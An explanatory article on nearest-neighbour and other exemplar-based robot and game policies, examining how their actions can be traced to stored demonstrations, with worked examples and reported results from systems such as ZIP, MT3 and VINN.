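# Tracing the actions of nearest-neighbour and other exemplar-based policies to stored examples

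## Instance-based policies and what it means to trace an action

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent, such as a robot, observes to what it does next. Most learned policies today are neural networks. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs resemble an expert's actions, and after training the network uses only the weights to choose actions. An instance-based policy instead keeps the recordings of the expert. Each time it has to act, it searches them for situations like the present one and reuses what the expert did there.

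This is attractive to anyone who has to answer for the agent's behaviour. If a warehouse robot swerves into a shelf, an engineer can look up the recording that the swerve came from, watch it, and remove it if it is bad. Researchers often call such policies interpretable for this reason. However, the link from an action to a recording may not explain the action or give an outsider something to check. That depends largely on how the policy finds its recordings and how it uses them.

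### Stored examples and fitted weights

The recordings are usually demonstrations, which are sequences of observations and actions by an expert, such as a person steering the robot by remote control. An exemplar is a piece of a demonstration that pairs a situation with the action, or short run of actions, that the expert took in it. The store is the full set of exemplars that the policy can search while it runs, and the query is the current observation, which the policy tries to match.

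Matching an observation to a stored example requires a measure of similarity. When the observation is a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, the policy can compare them directly, typically by straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Camera images are harder to compare because two images of the same doorway can differ in nearly every pixel. Designers therefore often pass images through an encoder, a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, and compute distances between embeddings.

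The k-nearest-neighbour rule finds the k exemplars closest to the query and combines their outputs, usually by majority vote for categories and by averaging for quantities such as a steering angle. With k = 1, the policy carries out the action of the closest exemplar, which makes it a copying policy.

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, write the whole family in one line:

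f(x) = σ({(xₘ, yₘ) : xₘ ∈ s(Xₘ, x)})

Here x is the query and Xₘ is the set of stored situations. The function s selects the stored situations relevant to the query, and σ turns their labels or actions yₘ into an output. In a copying policy, s returns one exemplar and σ outputs its action unchanged. An instance-based policy needs its stored examples whenever it acts. The linear model from the same paper, f(x) = θ·x + θ₀, uses examples only during training, to set θ, so deleting the dataset afterwards would not change its outputs.

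A network trained on demonstrations gets its behaviour from them, but it is hard to trace one output back to a few of them, because each demonstration changed many weights slightly and each weight reflects many demonstrations. With k-nearest neighbours, "the model is the data", as Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019) write in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. They call the inputs of a query "context features" and the values to predict "action features", which shows how little predicting a label differs from choosing an action in this kind of model.

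The two kinds of policy overlap somewhat. A policy that compares embeddings keeps its examples, but it compares them using an encoder, which is a network with fitted weights.

### Where the rule comes from

The nearest-neighbour rule began in statistics and was not developed to explain decisions. In *Nonparametric Discrimination*, a report written at Berkeley under a US Air Force contract, Fix and Hodges (1951) considered how to decide which of two populations an observation comes from. The usual method assumed that both populations followed normal distributions with the same covariance, and estimated the unknown parameters from samples. Fix and Hodges feared very bad results when the data did not even roughly meet those assumptions, so they wanted a procedure that assumed no parametric form.

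One of their proposals was to choose a number k, take a region around the observation just large enough to contain k points from the two samples combined, and compare the proportion of each sample that falls inside. They proved that, under weak restrictions on the two distributions, the probability that this rule agrees with the likelihood-ratio procedure for exactly known distributions approaches one as the samples grow. This holds when k grows without bound but becomes a vanishing fraction of the sample sizes.

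That theorem does not cover the copying policy, where k stays at 1. With unlimited data, a one-neighbour classifier has only the weaker guarantee that it errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. Both results concern accuracy, and they hold whether or not a person finds the neighbours illuminating.

Case-based reasoning, which grew out of Roger Schank's work with his students at Yale in the early 1980s, is closer to a policy that acts. It solves a new problem by recalling old ones, in four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit, and retain the result as a new case. One early system, Lockheed's CLAVIER, laid out composite parts for baking in an industrial oven. A copying policy retrieves and reuses but does not revise, so the robot repeats an old action whether or not it quite fits the new situation. This keeps tracing simple, because the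 robot executes exactly the stored action.

Computer scientists also class these methods as lazy learning, which covers any method that delays generalising until a query arrives. Adding or removing an exemplar takes effect at the next query, without retraining, but the policy has to keep its exemplars and search them for every action.

### A robot with two exemplars

Suppose a robot observes only its position on the floor, as two numbers in metres. It stands at (0, 0) with an obstacle in front of it. Its store holds two exemplars from an expert who steered around the obstacle once to the left and once to the right. The action is −1 for a left turn and +1 for a right turn.

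| Exemplar | Recorded position | Recorded action | Distance from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 (left) | 1.0 |
| B | (0, 1.2) | +1 (right) | 1.2 |

A is closer. With k = 1 the policy copies A, and the robot steers left. (With k = 2 and a plain average the output would be 0, straight into the obstacle.)

A trace links an action to the exemplars that produced it and records their distances and, where several contribute, their weights. The trace for this action, −1, has a single entry, exemplar A, at distance 1.0 and with all the weight.

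### Source, selection and dependence

A person who calls the robot's action traceable may have any of three questions in mind. The source question is which exemplar supplied the action, the selection question is why the policy chose that exemplar, and the dependence question is whether the action would have differed without it. In casual use, people treat these as one question. All three have short answers in the example, but the answers depend on different information.

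The source is A, because the policy copied the value −1 from A's record. B contributed nothing to that value. In a copying policy this answer is exact and takes almost no extra work, since the program already identifies the exemplar it copies and only has to record its name. If the demonstrations were well documented, the engineer can also find which one A came from, who drove and when. The record includes the expert's reason for turning left at (1, 0) only if the expert wrote it down.

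Explaining the selection also requires B, because the policy chose A for being nearer, at a distance of 1.0 compared with 1.2 for B. The choice was fairly close. The points equidistant from A and B form the line 1.2y = x + 0.22, which passes about 0.14 metres from the robot, and the robot would have steered right from anywhere on the far side of it. A trace that names only A does not contain enough information to show this. The selection also depends on counting a metre along one axis the same as a metre along the other, a decision that appears in neither exemplar.

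Testing whether the action depends on A requires running the policy again. Removing A from the store and presenting the same query makes B the nearest exemplar and changes the action from −1 to +1, so the action does depend on A. If B is removed instead, the robot still steers left. The action depends on A because the next nearest exemplar, B, happened to record the opposite action. Had B also recorded a left turn, the action would still have traced to A, at distance 1.0, but deleting A would not have changed it.

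Hazard and colleagues claim more than this. They say that an auditor can see at once which records lay behind a decision, and that changing or deleting those records would have had a "direct effect" on it. That is right for exemplar A but too strong as a general statement about nearest-neighbour models, as a worked example in Guidotti and colleagues shows. Their model uses lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide to classify a patient as positive or negative for Covid-19, by a vote among the five nearest earlier patients. Four of those were negative and one was positive, so the verdict is negative. If the nearest of the five, at a distance of only 0.01, is removed, the sixth-nearest patient takes its place, and even if that patient was positive, the vote is still three to two for negative. The same holds for each of the other negative neighbours, and removing the positive one cannot shrink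 the majority. All five patients were evidence for the verdict, but removing any one of them would not have changed it. "Direct effect" could be read more generously as an effect on the vote count, but an auditor who wants to know which record to blame will probably care about the verdict.

### Interpretable by construction, on a condition

Instance-based policies are usually contrasted with black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. It observes that "explanation" in the field mostly means a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A model that is interpretable by construction doesn't need a separate model, because people can inspect the computation that produced the output. In a nearest-neighbour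 model, that computation consists of looking up records and combining them.

Hazard and colleagues start from the idea that decisions should be "directly traceable to the training data" that caused them. This is an aim, which they list among their motivations, and they worked for Diveplane, a company that was offering the technology to customers. They make a weaker claim about what k-nearest neighbours delivers, saying that its outputs are "usually traceable" to the data that influenced them. They also acknowledge that the data is not quite the whole model, since parameters define which neighbours count as near and a designer may add weights or other adjustments.

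Guidotti and colleagues argue that an instance-based model is inherently interpretable because it uses previous cases as evidence, as long as σ uses that evidence in an interpretable way, as majority votes and averages do. By the same standard, a neural network used as σ would need a separate argument that it is interpretable. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, argues more informally that a nearest-neighbour model may have billions of stored points as its parameters and still be interpretable in a sense, because its algorithm is simple enough for one to see why it made a choice.

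*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) credits nearest-neighbour classifiers with "algorithmic transparency" because their procedure is clear: find the most similar data point and assign its class. This is a low bar, since an engineer can know the procedure and still have no idea why a robot swerved on a particular occasion. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses the same term for a property of the learning algorithm, such as provable convergence to a unique solution. That meaning has little application to nearest-neighbour models, which involve almost no training.

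Lipton complained that papers declare models interpretable without arguing for it, and two of his other notions of interpretability are more demanding. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. In Lipton's view, even linear models, rule lists and decision trees, despite their reputation, are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same reasoning applies to nearest-neighbour models.

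The two-exemplar robot meets both standards, since anyone can compute two distances and understand a position on a floor. A nearest-neighbour model has no fitted coefficients that summarise its overall behaviour, so a person can learn about it only by looking at the neighbours behind individual decisions. With a real store, this helps only if the person can make sense of each neighbour. A record of two numbers is easy to understand, but Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that such explanations can be impractical when each record has hundreds or thousands of features. Hazard and colleagues seem aware of the issue too, since one merit they claim for their preferred distance measure is that it makes the model more transparent by letting the data stay in its original units.

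Guidotti and colleagues state this condition as a main requirement: the features on which a model decides must be interpretable, and if the model works in a transformed or latent space, someone must map that space back to the original inputs in a form people can understand. They then assume that interpretable features are always available for every type of data, and build the rest of their account on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a table of patients, but for a robot that matches camera images by their embeddings, whether the features are interpretable is most of what is in dispute.

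The engineer can display the stored picture, which answers the source question but doesn't explain the selection, because the policy compared only the pictures' embeddings. The engineer may notice that both pictures show the same red shelf and take this for the reason, when the shelf did not affect the distance between the embeddings.

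## Policies that copy one stored trajectory

Copying policies are the easiest kind to trace because each action they copy has exactly one source. Those built for games and robot arms are more complicated than the robot with two exemplars, though. They match camera images or 3D scans, then usually copy a whole run of actions from the matched recording, which may no longer suit the situation a hundred steps later.

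### A Minecraft agent that replays human players

Malato, Leopold and colleagues built ZIP (Zero-shot Imitation Policy), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and describe it in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024). They built it for the 2022 round of BASALT, a contest in which agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house. The organisers gave no reward signal for these tasks but supplied recordings of people doing them, with each video frame paired with the player's keyboard and mouse action.

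Before the agent plays, ZIP encodes the recordings with VPT (Video PreTraining), a network that OpenAI trained on more than 70,000 hours of internet video to predict a player's next action. ZIP uses the 1,024 numbers from which VPT computes its prediction, rather than the prediction itself, as the embedding. VPT also has a memory of the last 128 frames, so the embedding reflects about six seconds of play as well as the picture on the screen. The store holds one embedding for every recorded frame, together with the player's action.

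During play, the agent repeats the following steps:

1. It encodes the current screen with VPT.
2. It computes the L1 distance from this embedding to every stored one, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all 1,024 numbers. The stored frame with the smallest distance becomes the reference.
3. It executes the action recorded at the reference frame, moves one frame forward in that recording, encodes the new screen and measures the distance between the two again.
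4. It goes on copying from the same recording until a trigger starts a new search.

There are two triggers. The agent searches again when the distance has grown too much since the last search, or when it has followed one recording for too long. Malato and colleagues set these limits to a factor of 2.0 and to 128 steps. If the last search took place at step s, when the distance was d(s), the next one takes place at the first step t for which

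d(t) > 2.0 × d(s)  or  t − s = 128.

The game runs at 20 steps per second, so the agent never follows one match for more than 6.4 seconds. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first trigger in the contest version was a fixed distance rather than a multiple of the distance at the last search.

### The trace of a short episode

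*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer paper on the same agent, plots the searches from one successful episode. The store held 25 recordings. The agent entered a cave after about 15 seconds, wandered around in it and died after 30. It searched six times, so it followed each match for about 100 frames on average. Four of the six searches landed among frames that show caves.

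The table below is an invented trace for an episode of the same length, with distances in arbitrary units.

| Search at step | Trigger | Recording and frame | Distance at the search | Steps copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of episode | 7, frame 212 | 31 | 128 |
| 128 | 128-step limit | 19, frame 1,040 | 44 | 82 |
| 210 | Distance reached 89 | 4, frame 2,310 | 52 | 90 |
| 300 | Distance reached 105 | 12, frame 2,875 | 38 | 128 |
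| 428 | 128-step limit | 9, frame 1,655 | 41 | 82 |
| 510 | Distance reached 83 | 21, frame 1,990 | 77 | 90 |

Suppose someone wants to know why the agent jumped at step 250. After the search at step 210, the agent began copying recording 4 from frame 2,310, so 40 steps later it copied the action at frame 2,350. Anyone with the recordings can open recording 4 at that frame and watch the player jump. Six rows trace all 600 actions to their sources in this way, and none requires interpretation.

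Because the limit is twice the starting distance, the agent lets the distance grow most for the recordings that matched worst at the start. The match at step 510 was already poor, with a starting distance of 77, and the agent would have followed that recording until the distance passed 154, whereas it dropped recording 19 at 89. A fixed limit would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it, and a sum of differences between VPT's internal numbers has no natural unit.

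Testing whether an outcome depended on a stored example is also harder than testing a single decision. For the two-exemplar robot, it was enough to delete an exemplar and present the same query again. Here, deleting recording 19 changes the agent's action at step 128, so the agent then sees different screens, and all the later searches may return different frames. Testing whether the death at step 600 depended on recording 19 therefore requires replaying the episode from step 128. This is feasible in a game, but at best approximate with a physical robot.

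In the 2023 paper, Malato and colleagues noticed that the agent, using a store of 50 recordings, did worse than expected at finding caves. They swapped in a different 50 and reported a 20% increase in performance. The choice of recordings clearly matters, but comparing two batches does not show which recordings were responsible.

The trace doesn't explain why a match was good, either. In some of the videos that Malato and colleagues watched for the 2023 paper, the agent faced a cave, quickly turned around, and then headed back towards the same cave after a new search a few seconds later. A trace would lead to the recording in which a player turned away, but it wouldn't show why the search picked that recording. The researchers suggest that caves may contain enemies and that this influenced which frames came out as nearest, but this was a guess even though they had every embedding and distance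 available.

### How well ZIP played

ZIP came second in the 2022 contest, which drew 63 teams. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better, and the organisers turned these choices into scores. Milani and colleagues report that ZIP averaged 0.13 over the four tasks, against 0.73 for the winner and −0.32 for the organisers' baseline, a VPT network fine-tuned on the recordings. Two expert human players averaged 2.17 and 2.43. The winning team combined trained detectors with hand-written scripts for each task. ZIP had the best score of any agent at finding caves, but four teams beat it at making waterfalls.

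The contest scores are relative, so Malato and colleagues also measured how often the agent found a cave. They used 100 of the 5,466 available recordings as ZIP's store and fine-tuned VPT networks of three sizes on the same 100. Each agent played three-minute episodes in 20 game worlds chosen because they contained caves, and the researchers ran the whole test three times. An episode counted as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave, according to an image classifier with 97.89% validation accuracy. The 2023 paper reports a similar test.

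| Agent | Success, 2024 paper | Success, 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 43.3% (± 4.7) | 40% |
| Fine-tuned VPT, small | 28.3% (± 10.3) | 15% |
| Fine-tuned VPT, medium | 33.4% (± 4.7) | 25% |
| Fine-tuned VPT, large | 23.5% (± 15.5) | 30% |

ZIP did best in both papers. The largest network was the best of the three in one paper and the worst in the other, so small differences in this table probably mean little. In the 2024 test, ZIP's worst run, at 38.6%, was about as good as the best run of any network. These results apply to a small number of recordings, and in the 2023 paper Malato and colleagues said they would expect a network fine-tuned on the full dataset to behave more as the task requires. ZIP was also quicker to set up. Encoding the 100 recordings took 32 minutes on one graphics card, while fine-tuning the networks took 108 to 212 minutes.

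### A lookup table that can decline to act

ZIP always copies a stored example, because even an unfamiliar screen has a nearest stored frame for the agent to follow. The Action Lookup Table, a policy for a robot arm, can decline to copy. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it after finding that diffusion policies, a popular kind of neural policy, largely reproduce action sequences from their training data. They wanted a simpler system that does the same lookup explicitly and faster.

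Their encoder takes an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, an image from a fixed camera and, in one version, the position and orientation of the robot's hand. They trained it by contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each input and adjusts the network so that copies of the same input get similar embeddings and copies of different inputs get dissimilar ones. This training doesn't use the recorded actions, so two moments can get similar embeddings even if they call for different movements.

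Each entry in the table consists of an embedding, the ID of the demonstration it came from and the index of the frame within that demonstration. The ID and the index are all that a source trace needs, and other designs store much the same thing. In *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026), a memory of about 137,000 entries pairs each stored observation with the action chunk that followed it and the index of its source trajectory. (An action chunk is a short sequence of consecutive actions that the policy handles as one unit.)

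To act, the table encodes the current observation as z and looks for the stored embedding zᵢ with the highest cosine similarity:

sim(z, zᵢ) = z · zᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖zᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the highest similarity is at least a threshold γ, the robot follows the stored demonstration from the matching frame. If it is lower, the program flags the observation as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the store, and the robot carries out a safe fallback. An entry in the trace might read "demonstration 14, frame 33, similarity 0.93, threshold 0.9", or "no action copied; nearest was demonstration 14, frame 33, similarity 0.81". The second kind is useful because it records a decision not to copy.

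He and colleagues tested the table with 30 demonstrations of a robot grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. With the cup at the training positions and nothing else changed, the table retrieved the right demonstration every time. The version they ran on the real robot, with γ = 0.75 and no hand position, also completed every grasp. They then disturbed the scene in seven ways while leaving the cup at a training position. They added unfamiliar objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

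| Version | Disturbed scenes matched to the right demonstration | Disturbed scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No hand position, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 7 |
| No hand position, γ = 0.75 | 5 | 2 |
| With hand position, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 turned five refusals into five correct matches. The threshold does not affect which entry is nearest, so if both rows use the same trained encoder, the strict version had already found the right demonstration in those five scenes but rejected it. Those rejections were correct if the flag is meant to detect unfamiliar input, since the scenes were unlike the training data, but too cautious if it is meant to predict whether the copied motion would work.

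The last row shows that similarity scores depend on the encoder. One of the disturbed scenes scored below 0.75 when the encoder took only images as input, and above 0.9 when the hand position was added. So an outsider can't tell from a logged score of 0.93 whether a match was close without also knowing which encoder produced it and what scores that encoder usually gives.

The evidence is thin, with one result per scene and only one task. He et al. acknowledge that they tested only on small datasets and that the threshold, the length of training and another setting of the encoder needed careful tuning.

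### Retrieve, align, replay

In the disturbed scenes the cup never left its training positions, so a recorded motion could work unchanged. If the cup has moved, the robot has to shift the recorded motion to match. In *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, Di Palo and Johns (2023) split the problem into three steps. The robot retrieves the demonstration with the most similar-looking object, moves its gripper to the right place relative to the object in front of it, and replays the recorded motion from there.

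*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to many tasks with a method called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3). Given a command such as "open bottle", MT3 first narrows the store to demonstrations of that skill by matching the words. It then turns a 3D scan of the object into an embedding and picks the demonstration with the highest cosine similarity. MT3 makes this selection once, before the robot moves.

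What MT3 copies is a sequence of gripper velocities from the gripper's own point of view, such as "10 centimetres forward, then close". These instructions make sense only from the right starting place. The alignment step computes that place with the equation

T_test = T_δ T_demo

where T_demo is the position and orientation of the gripper at the start of the demonstration, and T_δ is the movement that would carry the object from where it was in the demonstration to where it is now. Applying the same movement to the gripper puts it in the same relation to the object as before.

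In a made-up two-dimensional example, a mug stands at (0.50, 0.20), in metres, during the demonstration. The gripper starts at (0.40, 0.20), facing the mug, and the recorded motion is 10 centimetres forward. The mug is then moved to (0.70, 0.50) and rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The gripper originally started 10 centimetres to the left of the mug, and the quarter-turn makes that 10 centimetres below it, so the new starting place is (0.70, 0.40), with the gripper facing up the page. Moving 10 centimetres forward from there reaches the mug. If the robot replayed the motion from the old starting place, its gripper would close 36 centimetres from the mug.

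These two outcomes come from the same demonstration, so a trace needs T_δ as well as the demonstration's ID to distinguish them. This matters in practice because T_δ is an estimate and can be badly wrong. Dreczkowski and colleagues found that when the robot had to grasp a kettle, the estimator sometimes missed the spout, which is small compared with the body, and got the orientation wrong by 180 degrees. The robot then replayed a good recording from the wrong side, an error that looking up the demonstration would not reveal.

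MT3 copies a stored demonstration only during the replay. A motion planner computes the movement to the starting position, and the demonstrators began recording only once the gripper was there. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the mug, that movement can't be traced to any demonstration.

Di Palo and Johns's robot searches its stored demonstrations again at every pass of the alignment loop until the gripper is within five millimetres of its goal, then replays the trajectory that belongs to the latest match. The robot may therefore replay a different demonstration from the one that guided the early part of its approach.

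### Results on a thousand tasks

In the first of two stages of testing MT3, Dreczkowski and colleagues compared retrieval with trained networks over 3,450 runs on a real robot. They tested every combination of retrieval and networks for aligning and for handling the object, plus a single network that learned the whole movement. When they varied the number of demonstrations on a fixed set of tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than every alternative with 50. Each comparison used only 36 runs on training tasks and 24 on new ones. The single network was improving fastest at the upper end of the range, and the researchers expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data.

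In the second stage they gave MT3 one demonstration for each of 1,000 everyday tasks, which took 17 hours to record. They then ran every task twice, with 5 to 20 other objects nearby and the target object turned by up to 45 degrees. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of these runs. It also succeeded in 68% of runs on 100 further tasks, each run twice, with objects it had no demonstration for.

These results are close to the earlier ones of Di Palo and Johns, whose robot had one demonstration for each training object. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with those objects, 73% with new objects of the same kinds and 67% with new kinds of object. One of the new kinds was a banana, which the robot grasped by replaying its demonstration for a bottle lying on its side. Di Palo and Johns attribute the match to the roughly cylindrical shape of both objects. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the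 images, since the program produced only a similarity score between two sets of image features.

With MT3, even someone who knows exactly what the encoder measures may not be able to tell why an example was matched, because a single similarity score reflects both the shape of an object and its orientation. Given a mug with its handle to the left, the search may return the same mug with its handle to the right, or a different mug with its handle to the left. Dreczkowski and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a similar shape makes the recorded motion more suitable and a similar orientation makes it easier to transfer. They found that performance on familiar tasks fell as the store included more objects of the same kind.

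### Whether the recording still fits

Dreczkowski and colleagues list interpretability as a practical benefit of MT3. They write that during the replay, the robot's behaviour "never deviated from what was shown during demonstrations". A person can also overlay the two 3D scans before the robot acts and stop the robot if the scans do not line up. Both points are fair, and checking the overlay gives a person a real chance to catch the mistake with the kettle.

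The researchers acknowledge that once the replay starts, MT3 cannot notice an error or adjust its course. If the mug slips, the robot continues the motion as if it had not. Because the robot ignores what happens after the replay begins, its actions can be traced exactly to the stored trajectory, but a correct trace does little to show whether the later actions were appropriate.

An expert reviewed the failed runs on the 1,000 tasks, checking whether the system had picked out the object in the camera image, retrieved the right demonstration, estimated the object's position correctly and executed the motion successfully. Errors in retrieval accounted for 22.3% of the failures, errors in picking out the object for 19.5%, and errors in estimating its position for 23.9%. Another 29% arose later, mostly because an object sat differently in the gripper than it had in the demonstration. (The published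 shares add up to about 95%.) So in roughly half of the failures, the robot seems to have retrieved a suitable demonstration. An engineer who responded to each failure by deleting the retrieved demonstration would often delete a good one.

For comparison, He and colleagues also tested a simpler lookup that matched raw pixels without an encoder, and the result suggests the same thing. For the training positions, the lookup retrieved the right demonstration 100% of the time, but the robot completed only 63.3% of the grasps. He and colleagues don't explain the gap. Slow computation is an unlikely cause, because the diffusion policy took about 30 times as long per decision and completed every grasp. Perhaps the robot drifted slightly from the recording, and the pixel comparison worked poorly on the resulting views. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), which describes another policy that keeps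 its demonstrations, treats this kind of mismatch as the central challenge, because a robot's own history of observations and actions may not match any recorded one.

ZIP handles the problem better than MT3 because it compares the screen with the recording at every step and drops the recording when the two diverge. A trace that included the distance at every step, not only at each search, would show where the fit got worse. That distance would still measure only how similar two embeddings are. An agent facing a lake that closely resembles the recorded one can copy the player's steps and fall in because it is standing half a metre further forward.

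Malato and colleagues reran their cave test with settings meant to make the agent search more often, and it found a cave in 43.3% of episodes, the same as before. They lowered the step limit from 128 to 32 and the divergence factor from 2.0 to 1.0. With a factor of 1.0, any increase over the distance at the last search triggers a new one, so the agent should switch recordings much more often and leave a trace with many more rows.

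## Policies that combine several exemplars

A copied action reproduces the quirks of its recording, such as a slip of the expert's hand or a cup that stood two centimetres further left than it does now. Many instance-based policies therefore retrieve several exemplars and blend their actions. *Reflex* (2026), which describes a system that reuses a robot policy's own past decisions, argues that averaging several similar motions reduces the errors specific to any one of them. Blending complicates tracing, however, because the robot may execute an action that no expert took.

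### A weighted average of neighbours

Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, used such an average to make a robot open cabinet doors. Their policy, VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors), encodes the camera image, finds the k stored frames with the nearest embeddings and averages the recorded actions, with more weight on nearer frames. If dᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and aᵢ is the action recorded there, the output is

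â = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ,  where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

The weights are positive and sum to one, so each component of the output lies between the lowest and highest values recorded in the neighbours. The policy can therefore never exceed the fastest speed or sharpest turn among them.

With 71 stored demonstrations, VINN opened the door in 80% of 30 runs on three cabinets. A network trained on the same embeddings succeeded in 53.3%, and a network trained directly on the images never opened a door. When Pari and colleagues covered the signs and the handle on one cabinet, VINN succeeded in seven of ten runs and the network trained on embeddings in one. They didn't try copying a single neighbour on the robot. On held-out recordings, prediction error stopped improving noticeably once k passed 20. They warn that a very small k can make the motion jerky, while a large k lets unrelated examples influence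 it.

A trace of VINN lists the k neighbours with their distances and weights. The published pseudocode already collects most of this, since it stores each neighbour's distance, action and file path before computing the average. Before the robot executed the average, Pari and colleagues multiplied each component of the movement by a factor below one, partly to compensate for inaccuracies in how they had recovered the experts' movements from video. They also treated the gripper's state, which has four stages from open to closed, as a number, and converted the result back into a state with settings they tuned for each experiment. An outsider would need those factors and settings as well as the neighbours to reproduce what the robot did.

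### When the neighbours disagree

VINN assumes that an average of valid actions is itself a valid action, as Pari and colleagues acknowledge. The robot with two exemplars shows how this can fail. Exemplar A, at distance 1.0, records a left turn (−1), and exemplar B, at distance 1.2, records a right turn (+1). With k = 2, A's weight is exp(−1.0) / (exp(−1.0) + exp(−1.2)) = 0.55 and B's is 0.45, so the action is

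0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × (+1) = −0.10

The robot steers almost straight at the obstacle, which neither expert did. The trace is complete and correct, and both recordings in it are good.

How much the robot veers to the left depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. The policy in *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* makes this adjustable by dividing each distance by a temperature τ:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

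This is the softmax function, and VINN's weights are the special case τ = 1. The same two exemplars produce very different actions at different temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.495 | −0.01 |

At very low temperatures the policy nearly copies A, and at very high temperatures it nearly takes a plain average of the two. The temperature is not stored in either exemplar, so a trace that lists only exemplars and distances does not determine the action. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports that its bandwidth, a comparable setting, affected performance more than anything else.

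If the temperature stays fixed, the choice of units changes the weights. In centimetres, the distances in the example are 100 and 120, and B's weight at τ = 1 falls to about two billionths, so B has almost no effect and the robot turns left. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* avoids this by making the temperature proportional to the mean distance of the retrieved neighbours, so that rescaling every distance leaves the weights unchanged.

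A network trained to minimise squared error on demonstrations can have the same problem, because it learns the mean of the experts' actions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* with a network that first picks one of the available passages and then computes an action for it. In simulation, this network reached the goal in 96.5% of test cases of a kind seen in training and 95.2% of unseen ones. The best of four networks without this step reached it in 43% and 20%.

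Mode seeking does something similar for an average of exemplars. A mode here is a cluster of similar actions, and the policy reduces the weight of neighbours outside the dominant cluster. Suppose five neighbours have weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, and the first three turned left while the other two turned right. The plain weighted average is −0.30, a slight left turn. The left-turning neighbours hold 0.65 of the weight, so mode seeking favours them, and if it ignored the others completely, the action would be −1. With only A and B, the same rule would make the robot copy A, because A's weight of 0.55 is more than B's 0.45.

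Mode seeking can restore an action that an expert took, but the trace must then also list the neighbours that the policy discounted, because they help explain why the policy chose the left turn. Mode seeking is also limited because, as Peng and colleagues found, demonstrations that take different routes around an obstacle can have overlapping actions at a given moment, in which case the actions alone do not show which route each expert was on. A policy that chooses afresh at every step can also switch routes halfway. To discourage this, Peng and colleagues gave their network its previous choice as an input.

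### What averaging gains on LIBERO

The clearest evidence on whether combining exemplars improves a policy comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* used 40 of these tasks, 1,693 demonstrations and 2,000 test runs per policy. Its main policy retrieves the 13 nearest entries, at most one from each demonstration. Without that restriction, several of the nearest entries could easily be neighbouring frames of the same demonstration, and averaging their actions would be almost the same as copying one of them.

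The paper compares three versions. The first matches only camera images and succeeded in 88.7% of runs. The second also compares the robot's state, the instruction, the time elapsed and recent observations, and succeeded in 91.7%. The third uses an encoder adjusted so that frames with similar actions lie close together, and succeeded in 93.0%. Nine vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into robot actions, scored between 71.9% and 97.7%.

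The researchers then varied k in the 91.7% version and left the rest unchanged:

| Neighbours (k) | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% |
| 2 | 85.2% |
| 4 | 89.4% |
| 8 | 89.8% |
| 13 | 91.7% |
| 24 | 92.7% |
| 32 | 91.7% |

Each figure is uncertain by about ±1.2 percentage points, so the differences at the bottom of the table may be noise. The gap between one neighbour and several is far too large to be noise. The gap was widest on the longest tasks, where success rose from 60.4% with one neighbour to 81.4% with thirteen. The paper doesn't test why, but one plausible explanation is that small errors in a single recording have more time to build up on a long task.

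The policy that performs better is therefore harder to trace. With k = 1, an engineer can trace a movement by watching one clip, but with k = 13 there are thirteen clips to watch, and the robot's movement may match none of them. Using four neighbours reduces this conflict, because it brings 10.8 of the 13.1 points gained by going from one neighbour to thirteen, and a person can still watch four clips and compare them.

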